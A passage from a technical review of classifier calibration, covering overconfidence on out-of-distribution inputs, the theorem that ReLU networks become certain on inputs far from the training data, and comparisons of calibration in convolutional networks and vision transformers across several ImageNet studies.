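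Calibration has no clear meaning when an input belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Every prediction is then wrong, so a calibrated confidence would have to be zero. But the class probabilities sum to one, so with $K$ classes the confidence can't fall below $1/K$, which is 0.5 for a classifier that only distinguishes cats from dogs. One could mix known and unknown inputs and count the unknown ones as errors, but the result would depend on the proportion of unknown inputs. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on every input and gets 90% of known images right. It is overconfident by 9 percentage points if a tenth of the inputs are unknown, and by 45 points if half are.

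Researchers therefore usually report two other numbers. One is the mean confidence on unknown inputs, which is ideally close to $1/K$. The other is AUROC, here the probability that a random known input gets a higher confidence than a random unknown one. An AUROC of 50% means that confidence separates known from unknown inputs no better than chance.

### Fooling images and the first benchmark

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a search for meaningless images that a network would classify with high confidence. The search altered images at random and kept any change that raised the confidence in some class. Within 200 rounds, it produced images that looked nothing like digits but that a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, classified with a median confidence of 99.99%.

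An ImageNet network was harder to fool than one trained on MNIST. A search that changed pixels independently reached a median confidence of 22% after 20,000 rounds, although confidence exceeded 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. A search over regular patterns, with symmetry and repeated shapes, reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds. Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with the fooling images as an additional class. This lowered the median for new patterns to 12% on ImageNet but did not help on MNIST, even after 15 repetitions.

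Such a search shows that confident errors exist but doesn't measure how common they are, because it keeps only the images with the highest confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested networks on noise and unrelated images that were not optimised for high confidence. Their MNIST network had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise. On photographs of scenes, mean confidence was 72% for a CIFAR-10 network and 56% for a CIFAR-100 network.

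These values are far above $1/K$, but confidence was usually higher still on known images. AUROC was 90% for the digits against noise, and 95% and 91% for the two CIFAR networks against scenes. Ranking inputs by confidence therefore helped separate known images from unfamiliar inputs, even though the confidence values were misleading as probabilities. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as still hard to beat.

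### Why a ReLU network becomes certain far away

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that scaling up almost any input eventually makes such a network nearly certain of some class. The argument has five steps:

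1. For a given input, each unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, every logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Convolutions, shortcuts and pooling preserve this property.
2. A network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many patterns of on and off. The input space therefore divides into finitely many regions, each with its own affine function. The regions are convex: a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it.
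3. Take an input $x$ and move outward along the ray $\alpha x$ by increasing $\alpha$. Because of convexity, the ray can't leave a region and return to it later, so it must eventually stay in one region for good.
4. In this last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, with fixed weights $v_k$ and a constant $a_k$. The difference between two logits is

$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l),$$

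which grows linearly with $\alpha$ unless the first term is zero.

5. If one class has the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and softmax gives it a probability that approaches one.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, so that ties for the largest value occur only in a negligible set of directions. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, and they know of no way to make training violate it on purpose. The proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so the result holds for random weights and for a network that is perfectly calibrated on its source data. This kind of overconfidence therefore requires neither memorisation nor a shortage of data.

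A two-class example shows how quickly confidence rises with distance from the decision boundary, the set of points where both classes have a probability of one half. In this example, the difference between the logits equals that distance. The last column shows confidence when the logits are divided by a temperature of 2.

| Distance | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
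| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |

Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence, so it reaches 0.993 at a distance of 10 instead of 5. Confidence still approaches 1 as distance grows at any finite temperature, because a linear function divided by a constant still grows linearly.

Other classifiers don't become certain in this way. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances to the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

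$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}.$$

Each term is a bump around one training point, with height $c_{kl}$ and a width set by $\gamma$. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the probabilities approach $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also calculate how far away this happens. With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and bump heights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, both probabilities are within 0.05 of one half for any input more than about 2.2 from every training point.

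### From unbounded inputs to images

Pixel values are bounded, so an image can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues state that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. The theorem describes what happens beyond the valid pixel range, and experiments are needed to determine whether networks are overconfident on strange images within that range.

One experiment multiplied noise images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). When the scaled images were clipped back to the valid pixel range, nearly all still had a confidence above 95%. But at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of pixel values to the maximum. Many of the clipped images must therefore have been almost white and very similar, so the result is weak evidence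 about images unlike the training data in general.

Their measurements on noise and unrelated datasets are more informative. They also tested two remedies that use noise images for half of each training batch and penalise any confidence above $1/K$ on them. The first trains on blurred noise without further changes. The second searches near each noise image for the image that gives the network's highest confidence, and trains on that instead. In the table, "worst-case noise" comes from a longer search of this kind. All values are mean confidences, and the lowest possible value is 10%.

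| Training set | Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Worst-case noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 65% | 37% | 24% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82% | 79% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-case noise | 100% | 99% | 11% |

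The remedies hardly changed the error rate on known images. They removed the excess confidence on the kind of noise used in training, and much of it on clothing and house numbers, but didn't reduce the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs. These photographs resemble the training images far more than noise does, so learning to give low confidence on noise doesn't lower confidence on them. In the scaling experiment, the second remedy raised the median factor for MNIST from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ but left the median for CIFAR-100 at 9.9. The network still became certain when inputs were scaled far enough, as the theorem requires.

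### Strange inputs with familiar features

Besides growing logits, a classifier can be highly confident on a strange image because the image has nearly the same features as a familiar one. This can happen because the classifier needs only the information that separates its classes. Suppose it reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image to 64 features, each a weighted sum of those values. The image can then change in at least 3,008 independent directions without changing any feature. After a large enough change in these directions, the image may no longer look like a cat, but the network's confidence in "cat" stays exactly the same. Deep networks aren't linear, but they also discard information, and cross-entropy training doesn't reward them for keeping details that don't help tell the known classes apart.

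In Nguyen and colleagues' patterns, the image that the network classified as a starfish had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the one it classified as a baseball had red stitching on white. Many patterns repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The network seems to have added up evidence from local parts regardless of whether they formed an object.

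Some of these features were common to several networks. When patterns evolved for one ImageNet network were shown to a network with a different design, the second network gave 21% of them the same label as the first, out of 1,000 possible labels. An average of three different networks still gave at least 90% confidence to fooling images for 231 classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the area that real members of the class occupy. An image deep inside such a region gets high confidence even if it is far from every training image.

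### Averaging over weights

Bayesian averaging over many plausible sets of weights, which gave calibrated predictions in Clarté and colleagues' linear model, also reduces overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove that for two classes this averaging keeps confidence below a limit smaller than one, however far away the input is.

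In the distance example, the logit difference at distance $r$ is $wr$ with $w = 1$. Suppose instead that $w$ is uncertain and follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $s$. The average probability is then approximately the sigmoid function of

$$z(r) = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}s^2r^2}}.$$

For large $r$, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to $r$, so $z$ approaches the constant $1.6/s$. With $s = 1$, confidence is 0.70 at a distance of 1 and 0.82 at a distance of 5, and it never exceeds 0.83 because about 16% of the plausible values of $w$ are negative and predict the other class. Moving outward makes the classifier more certain for each value of $w$, but it doesn't change that percentage.

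Kristiadi and colleagues show that a normal distribution over the last layer's weights is enough for the guarantee. They obtain this distribution with a Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining and, with two classes, leaves the predicted class unchanged. However, the limit need not be near one half. A larger $s$ lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on known images, so they chose the spread of the weights using both known images and noise. The table gives mean confidences. The two-class task was to distinguish the two CIFAR-10 classes that are hardest to tell apart.

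| Task | Test images | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Last layer averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | Known classes | 96% | 91% | 76% |
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | Noise × 100 | 99% | 98% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Known classes | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 63% | 55% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 99% | 98% | 17% |
| MNIST | Noise × 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

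Averaging worked well on extreme noise in most cases, but on the two-class task it also lowered confidence on known images to 76%. That was probably much too low, because temperature scaling had adjusted this confidence to about 91%, which should be close to the accuracy. On MNIST, averaging over the last layer failed, and only a method that covered all layers and needed more computation brought confidence down to 56%. The theorem doesn't cover tasks with more than two classes.

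On house numbers, averaging reduced confidence but barely improved the ranking, because confidence also fell on known images. AUROC was 95.8% for the ordinary network and 96.4% with averaging. The ordinary network's 63% confidence was well below the 80% that Hein and colleagues measured for the same two datasets, so confidence on unknown images depends strongly on the details of the network or its training.

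In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prevent high confidence far from the training data without averaging. They add a class for unknown inputs, whose logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features. Squares grow faster than the features, so this logit overtakes all the others far from the data. They train the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images. The table shows the share of unknown inputs that each CIFAR-10 classifier accepts as known when its threshold accepts 95% of known images.

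| Method | Noise × 10,000 | Six sets of unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51% |
| Equal class probabilities as targets for unrelated images | 100% | 12% |
| Density model of the features | 0% | 38% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6% |

The second and third rows show that the two problems are largely separate. Training on unrelated images helped with other images in the valid range but not with extreme noise. The density model rejected all the extreme noise but accepted many ordinary images of unknown classes. A proof that confidence stays low far from the data therefore gives little assurance that it will be low for a photograph of a new class.

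### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Networks can also become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs differed more from the training data, outputs usually moved towards a constant, close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For cross-entropy, that best prediction is the class frequencies in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it gives each a probability of 0.1.

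Kang and colleagues tested CNNs on images and a transformer on text, using eight datasets whose shifts included corrupted pictures, sketches and product reviews from new users. They measured how far each test set differed from the training data by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The more they differed, the closer the outputs generally came to the constant. Networks that predicted both a number and its variance predicted a larger variance on inputs less like the training data, which rules out the explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

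Their explanation is that the later layers respond strongly only to the few directions in feature space that training images use. The features of a strange input lie partly outside these directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. This leaves the bias terms, constants that the network adds regardless of the input and that roughly encode the class frequencies. Suppose a ten-class network with equal biases normally gives the predicted class a logit 8 higher than each of the others, for a confidence of 0.997. If the signal falls by half, the confidence is 0.86. At a quarter of the signal it is 0.45, and with no signal it is 0.10.

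Measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks support this account. The signal in later layers weakened as the shift increased, and for the two smaller datasets the bias terms alone gave outputs close to the constant. Kang and colleagues also prove a version of this account for simplified networks in which each layer responds almost entirely to a single direction.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to cause errors, produced a stronger signal than ordinary digits and moved the outputs away from the constant. One kind of pixel noise had the same effect in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. The estimated ages rose with the noise, perhaps because the network responded to uneven texture as it does to wrinkles, which would be another case of a strange input with familiar features. They can't yet say exactly when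 outputs drift toward the constant.

The result for product reviews is weaker than it looks. To strengthen the shift, the researchers kept only the reviews that the network misclassified. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence tends to be lower on errors, so this selection would move the average output towards the constant even without a shift.

Drifting towards the constant prediction also doesn't guarantee calibration, because accuracy may fall faster than confidence. If one class is very common, the constant prediction is itself highly confident, because it gives that class a probability near one.

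Kang and colleagues suggest choosing a loss for which the best constant prediction leads to a safe action. In their example, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns nothing. On unfamiliar inputs, a network that predicts the reward of each action on ten classes drifts towards −3.5 for every answer and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains more often. It earned more points than an ordinary classifier that always answered. However, an ordinary classifier could also abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.8, the break-even point for these rewards. The experiment included such a rule only with a temperature fitted on the shifted data, so it doesn't show whether predicting rewards is better than using a threshold chosen in advance.

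### When each account applies

The drift towards a constant and the theorem about distant inputs are compatible, because an input's direction and length have separate effects. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every logit by 100. An unfamiliar input of length 1 may produce a logit difference of only 0.1, which gives a confidence of 0.52. The same input scaled to length 100 produces a difference of 10 and a confidence of 0.99995. The theory of Kang and colleagues covers only inputs up to length 1, whereas the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies as length increases without limit.

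Extreme confidence is therefore most likely where input values have no upper bound, for instance when someone enters a laboratory result in the wrong units and makes it a thousand times too large. It also depends on the network's design. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation doesn't necessarily bound them, because at prediction time it uses fixed statistics from the training data. Bounded logits can still be large, and a lead of 10 over the other logits is enough for near certainty.

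For images within the valid range, the drift towards a constant is the better guide to a network's confidence, unless the image was deliberately chosen to fool the network or happens to contain features of a known class. But confidence often stays far above that constant. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 74% to 80% on four unrelated image sets, which was lower than its 95% on known images but still well above 10%.

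The drift also happens only if the features respond to the change. If a corrupted image keeps most of the features of a clean one, as with the satellite-pretrained encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested, the signal is unlikely to weaken much, and the network responds as it would to a familiar image.

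## How convolutional networks and vision transformers differ in calibration

The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found overconfident were all convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Vision transformers (ViTs) have since become a common alternative, and Minderer and colleagues found them among the best-calibrated classifiers on ImageNet. Later studies, however, found that many newer networks of both kinds were underconfident.

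### Filters and attention

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. For an image with one value $x(r,c)$ per pixel, a 3 × 3 filter with weights $w$ computes

$$y(r,c) = \sum_{i=-1}^{1}\sum_{j=-1}^{1} w(i,j)\,x(r+i,\,c+j).$$

This formula contains the two main inductive biases of a CNN. One is locality, since each output depends on only nine neighbouring pixels. The other is sharing, since the same nine weights apply everywhere, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner also detects it in the opposite one. Distant parts of the image can influence each other only through several layers. After two such layers an output depends on a 5 × 5 area, and after ten on a 21 × 21 area. (Most CNNs speed this up by shrinking the image between layers.)

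The restriction greatly reduces the number of weights in a layer. Suppose a layer turns a 56 × 56 grid, with 64 values at each position, into another grid of the same size. It needs about 37,000 weights with 3 × 3 filters, compared with about 40 billion if it could connect every input value to every output value.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches instead. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 × 16. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and passes the lists through attention layers, in which every patch can draw on every other. If the matrix $X$ has one row per patch, attention is

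$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{X W_q W_k^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{D_k}}\right) X W_v,$$

where training sets the matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, and $D_k$ is the number of columns of $W_k$. The fraction holds a score for each pair of patches. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and the layer uses them to average the rows of $XW_v$. With three patches and scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

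After training, a CNN's filters have the same weights for every image, whereas attention computes new weights for each one. The attention formula doesn't favour nearby patches, so even the first layer can combine information from opposite corners. A ViT therefore has to learn from data that neighbouring patches tend to belong together. It still has a little of a CNN's inductive bias, because each patch covers a small area and the ViT applies the same matrices to every patch.

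Many recent designs mix the two. The Swin transformer restores some locality by restricting attention to small windows, which it shifts between layers. ConvNeXt is a CNN that borrows components other than attention from transformers. MLP-Mixer mixes patches using learned weights that are the same for every image, without sliding filters or attention. These biases affect which patterns a network learns easily, but none directly implies that its confidence will be too high or too low.

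### 180 networks on ImageNet

Minderer and colleagues collected measurements for 180 networks from 16 families. On ImageNet, they fitted temperatures on 10,000 images and computed ECE on another 40,000, using 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were accurate and well calibrated without recalibration. They did better than AlexNet, the first CNN to win the ImageNet challenge, and the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. BiT is a family of large residual networks, so CNNs can be well calibrated too.

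The families differed more clearly after temperature scaling, when ViTs had a lower ECE than BiTs at any given accuracy. Two other kinds of residual network did worse than BiT: SimCLR, which is pretrained without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL, which is pretrained on social-media images with hashtags as labels.

The best temperatures also indicate whether each network was overconfident or underconfident. Most were slightly overconfident on ImageNet. The clear exception was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of CNNs that was strongly underconfident. The ViTs' advantage in this comparison was a smaller calibration error, and they were not generally underconfident.

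Within most families, larger networks made fewer mistakes but were slightly worse calibrated. The larger of two ViTs had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, while the smaller had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. Sampling noise can't explain the larger ViT's higher ECE, because noise inflates ECE more for the less accurate network. With 400 images per bin, a perfectly calibrated network as accurate as the smaller ViT would have an ECE of about 1% from noise alone.

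These differences in ECE usually matter less than the differences in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues calculated the cost to a user who pays a fixed price for each image passed to a human and a higher price for each mistake. The larger of the two ViTs was cheaper at every price and every share of images passed on. Of two BiTs, the smaller had an ECE 0.9 percentage points lower but an error rate eight points higher. It was cheaper only if the user passed on more than about 70% of the images.

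The effect of size reversed on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, where the larger networks in most families stayed better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling. Most networks became more overconfident as the corruption increased, but calibration deteriorated more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families. If no other network was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given network on the original images, that generally remained true on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. This is more encouraging than the results of Ovadia and colleagues, who compared methods on a fixed architecture.

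### Does more pretraining data change calibration?

The ViTs were pretrained on very large image collections, which might explain their good calibration. Minderer and colleagues tested this by comparing BiT networks that were pretrained on datasets of different sizes and then all fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives ECE after temperature scaling, so the remaining errors are a mix of overconfidence and underconfidence.

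| Pretraining set | Images | ECE, BiT-R50x1 | ECE, BiT-R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

With more than 200 times as many pretraining images, the smaller network's ECE hardly changed, and the larger one's changed in no consistent direction. Accuracy rose, particularly for the larger network. These networks also differed in pretraining length, so the researchers then varied one factor at a time. The number of images still had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer pretraining lowered the larger network's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%, which is the usual trade-off between accuracy and calibration within a model family.

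This is good evidence that more pretraining images would not make a BiT as well calibrated as a ViT. It is weaker evidence about ViTs, because the test included only CNNs. ViTs have to learn locality from data, so more pretraining images may affect their calibration differently.

### Underconfident transformers

*Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) measured the signed calibration error of several networks on ImageNet. (The paper subtracts confidence from accuracy, so its signs are the reverse of the signed gap used here.) Two CNNs, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, were overconfident, while two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, were underconfident. Other sizes and versions of each network erred in the same direction.

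Two further results did not follow the division between CNNs and transformers. ConvNeXt-Tiny was underconfident although it is a CNN. DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, was underconfident by 11.6 percentage points. Its ECE was also 11.6%, so its confidence must have been below its accuracy in practically every bin. But a second version of DeiT-Ti, trained partly on the outputs of a CNN (a method called distillation), was overconfident, although distillation added no convolutions to it.

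Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, tested a wider range of networks on half of the ImageNet validation images. Most of the transformers, including Swin, DeiT and BEiT, were underconfident, but the original ViT was slightly overconfident. The older CNNs (ResNet34, DenseNet121 and VGG16) were also overconfident. But the largest errors were underconfidence in two CNNs, ConvMixer (ECE 17.4%) and EfficientNet (ECE 14.5%).

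Their own signed score weights classes in an unusual way, so its size is hard to interpret. For some networks, though, they also give the share of classes with each sign and the average gap among those classes. ImageNet classes are about equally large, so these figures yield the ordinary signed gap. In Swin, 85.8% of the classes were underconfident by an average of 11.6 percentage points and 14.2% were overconfident by 9.2 points:

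$$-0.858 \times 11.6 + 0.142 \times 9.2 = -8.6.$$

The same calculation gives −6.4 points for DeiT, −16.4 for ConvMixer and +1.8 for ViT. All four values are close in size to the corresponding network's ECE, so most of each network's miscalibration was in one direction, either overconfidence or underconfidence.

Ao and colleagues argue that temperature scaling "overly calibrates" such networks because it leaves more than half of the classes underconfident. Their figures don't support this for Swin. After scaling, 64% of its classes were underconfident by 5.3 points and 36% were overconfident by 9.2, so the signed gap was only −0.1. They also grouped images by true class, which can make even a calibrated network look miscalibrated.

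### The newest networks in Hekler's comparison

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older networks (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a version of Swin) with three more recent ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). BEiT and EVA are transformers whose pretraining included filling in hidden parts of images. On ImageNet, the recent networks were more accurate but underconfident, while the older ones were overconfident.

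ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%. It was underconfident, so its mean confidence must have been around 77%. ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 3.8%. Hekler and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration now trade off, contrary to what Minderer and colleagues found.

That conclusion is based on the uncorrected confidence of six networks. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and ViT's to 2.1%, so after one adjustment ConvNeXt, the more accurate network, was at least as well calibrated. More flexible corrections, such as isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve from old probabilities to new ones, did better still for all six. The trade-off therefore comes mostly from uniform underconfidence, which is the easiest error to correct as long as the data stay the same.

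### Why a shift can improve an underconfident network

When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images, the recent networks lost accuracy, but their ECE fell. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same in the underconfident EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. The fall in accuracy offset the initial underconfidence, as it did with label smoothing on ImageNet-V2.

Let $g$ be the signed gap on the original images and $d$ the fall in accuracy minus the fall in confidence, so the gap after the shift is $g + d$. The example below starts with nine points of underconfidence, about the same as ConvNeXt's. The last column shows the case where this underconfidence is removed on the original images, assuming $d$ stays the same.

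| Corruption | Accuracy | Confidence | $d$ | Gap | Gap after recalibrating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 77% | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Mild | 78% | 72% | 3 | −6 | +3 |
| Medium | 66% | 64% | 7 | −2 | +7 |
| Severe | 50% | 54% | 13 | +4 | +13 |

Recalibration helps on the original and mildly corrupted images and hurts on the others. It changes the size of the gap from $|g+d|$ to $d$, so for an underconfident network it hurts once $d$ exceeds half the original underconfidence (a threshold of 4.5 points here). If $g$ is positive, recalibration always helps.

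The measurements broadly fit this rule. At corruption levels 4 and 5, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points relative to no recalibration, and the more flexible corrections also worsened its calibration. Recalibration harmed EVA even on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is mild. It helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 and harmed it only on the much harder ImageNet-A. It helped ResNet-50 and ViT, which started out overconfident, on both datasets.

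Hekler and colleagues describe the recent networks as more robust, and recommend ConvNeXt partly for that reason. A falling ECE is poor evidence for this. On ImageNet-V2 it fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the recent networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older ones. These ranges overlap, so both groups may have moved towards overconfidence by similar amounts, with the recent networks starting out underconfident and the older ones overconfident. As Minderer and colleagues point out, an underconfident network is merely tuned to a strong shift, and is worse calibrated without one. In their own tests, temperature scaling removed the apparent improvement of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, and its ECE then rose with corruption, as it did for every other family.

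The recent networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones after recalibration, even under severe shifts, which is better evidence of robustness. ConvNeXt also stayed underconfident under severe corruption and on ImageNet-A. However, the recent networks were more accurate, which limits how overconfident they can become, and the way ImageNet-A's images were selected puts the ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

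### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also adapted ImageNet-pretrained ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT networks to four medical tasks. They first trained a new last layer on the medical images and then the whole network, with smaller steps for the early layers.

| Task | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours in ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Pneumonia in children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | 2 |
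| Pigmented skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal disease in optical scans | 109,309 | 4 |

Both CNNs, ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt, were more accurate and had a lower ECE than the two transformers on all four tasks. On ImageNet, by contrast, ViT had been far better calibrated than ConvNeXt before scaling. The study does not report whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident. If they were overconfident, the CNNs' lower ECE could be largely due to their lower error rates.

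The result for breast tumours is weak evidence on its own, because only part of the 780 images can serve as a test set, and that is too few to measure ECE reliably. The agreement across all four tasks is more persuasive, though four networks are a small sample of the many convolutional networks and vision transformers.

On corrupted skin images, ECE rose with the error rate in all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen on ImageNet. BEiT's ECE rose least, but ConvNeXt's was the lowest. Temperature scaling worked about as well on skin lesions as it had on ImageNet. It worked less well on the other three tasks, but was still more reliable there than the flexible methods that had done best on ImageNet.

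### 523 ready-made classifiers

*What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) reports the largest comparison, which covers 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public software libraries. It uses ECE with 15 bins to measure calibration and AUROC to measure how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. A group of ViTs did better than all other networks on both measures, even compared with networks of the same size. The group included ViTs trained with the original procedure or some later ones, but other ViTs did not do as well. The CNN families EfficientNet-V2 and GENet did worst.

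Good ranking has a large practical effect. The best ViT was 99% accurate when it answered only the 47% of images on which it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL never reached 95% accuracy, however few images it answered, but a small ViT with lower overall accuracy reached 95% on the half of the images on which it was most confident.

Larger networks were better calibrated in some families and worse calibrated in others. In DLA, a family of CNNs, ECE rose with size and accuracy while ranking improved. In XCiT, a family of transformers, ECE fell with size while ranking got worse. Minderer and colleagues had found that calibration got slightly worse with size in nearly all their families, but only after temperature scaling. The results may differ because ECE measured before temperature scaling includes general overconfidence or underconfidence, which can change with size in either direction.

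Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks with the same design and training except for one ingredient. Distillation improved ECE and ranking more than any other ingredient, including pretraining on a larger dataset, and it often helped even when the teacher network was poorly calibrated. These comparisons don't show whether distillation corrected overconfidence or underconfidence. In DeiT-Ti, where Kim and colleagues measured the direction of miscalibration, distillation reversed it.

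Temperature scaling usually improved ranking as well. Although it divides all logits by the same number, it can change the order of confidences between images when there are many classes. Suppose one image's top logit is 2 above the second highest and far above the rest, which gives a confidence of 0.88. In a second image, the top logit is 8 above each of 999 others, which gives a confidence of 0.75. A temperature of 0.5 doubles these gaps, and the confidences become 0.98 and 0.9999, so the second image now ranks first.

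### Where the measurements disagree

The table collects the results for uncorrected networks, with percentages for ECE where a study states them.

| Study | Networks | Data | Sign and size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minderer and colleagues | Most networks, CNNs and others | ImageNet | Slightly overconfident |
| | EfficientNet-NoisyStudent (CNN) | ImageNet | Strongly underconfident |
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet50, MobileNetV2 (CNNs) | ImageNet | Overconfident |
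| | ViT-B/16, Swin-T (transformers), ConvNeXt-Tiny (CNN) | ImageNet | Underconfident |
| | DeiT-Ti (transformer) | ImageNet | Underconfident, 11.6% |
| Ao and colleagues | ViT (transformer) | ImageNet | Overconfident, 2.2% |
| | Swin, DeiT, BEiT (transformers) | ImageNet | Underconfident, 8.7%, 6.4%, 5.7% |
| | ConvMixer, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt (CNNs) | ImageNet | Underconfident, 17.4%, 14.5%, 3.6% |
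| | ResNet34, VGG16, DenseNet121 (CNNs) | ImageNet | Overconfident, 4.0%, 3.3%, 3.0% |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt (CNN) | ImageNet | Underconfident, 9.4% |
| | BEiT, EVA (transformers) | ImageNet | Underconfident |
| | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ImageNet | Overconfident, 3.8% |
| | Swin (transformer), ResNet-50 (CNN) | ImageNet | Overconfident |
| | ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT, BEiT | Four medical tasks | Sign not given; ECE lower for the CNNs |
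| Galil and colleagues | 523 classifiers | ImageNet | Sign not given; ECE lowest for some ViTs |

Older CNNs such as ResNet and VGG were overconfident in every study that measured the direction of their miscalibration. The studies also agree that ConvNeXt is underconfident, though they report very different amounts. Ao and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt with 83.5% accuracy and Hekler and colleagues tested one with 86.2%, so the two ConvNeXts were different networks.

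Studies disagree most clearly about Swin. Kim and colleagues found it underconfident, as did Ao and colleagues, who lowered its ECE from 8.7% to 2.1% with temperature scaling. Hekler and colleagues group it with the overconfident older networks and report that temperature scaling hardly helped, on ImageNet or on shifted data. They suggest that something in Swin's design hinders recalibration, but Ao and colleagues' result makes this unlikely for Swin in general. Hekler and colleagues tested a different version, Swin-S3-B, which may have been overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. A single temperature can't correct both.

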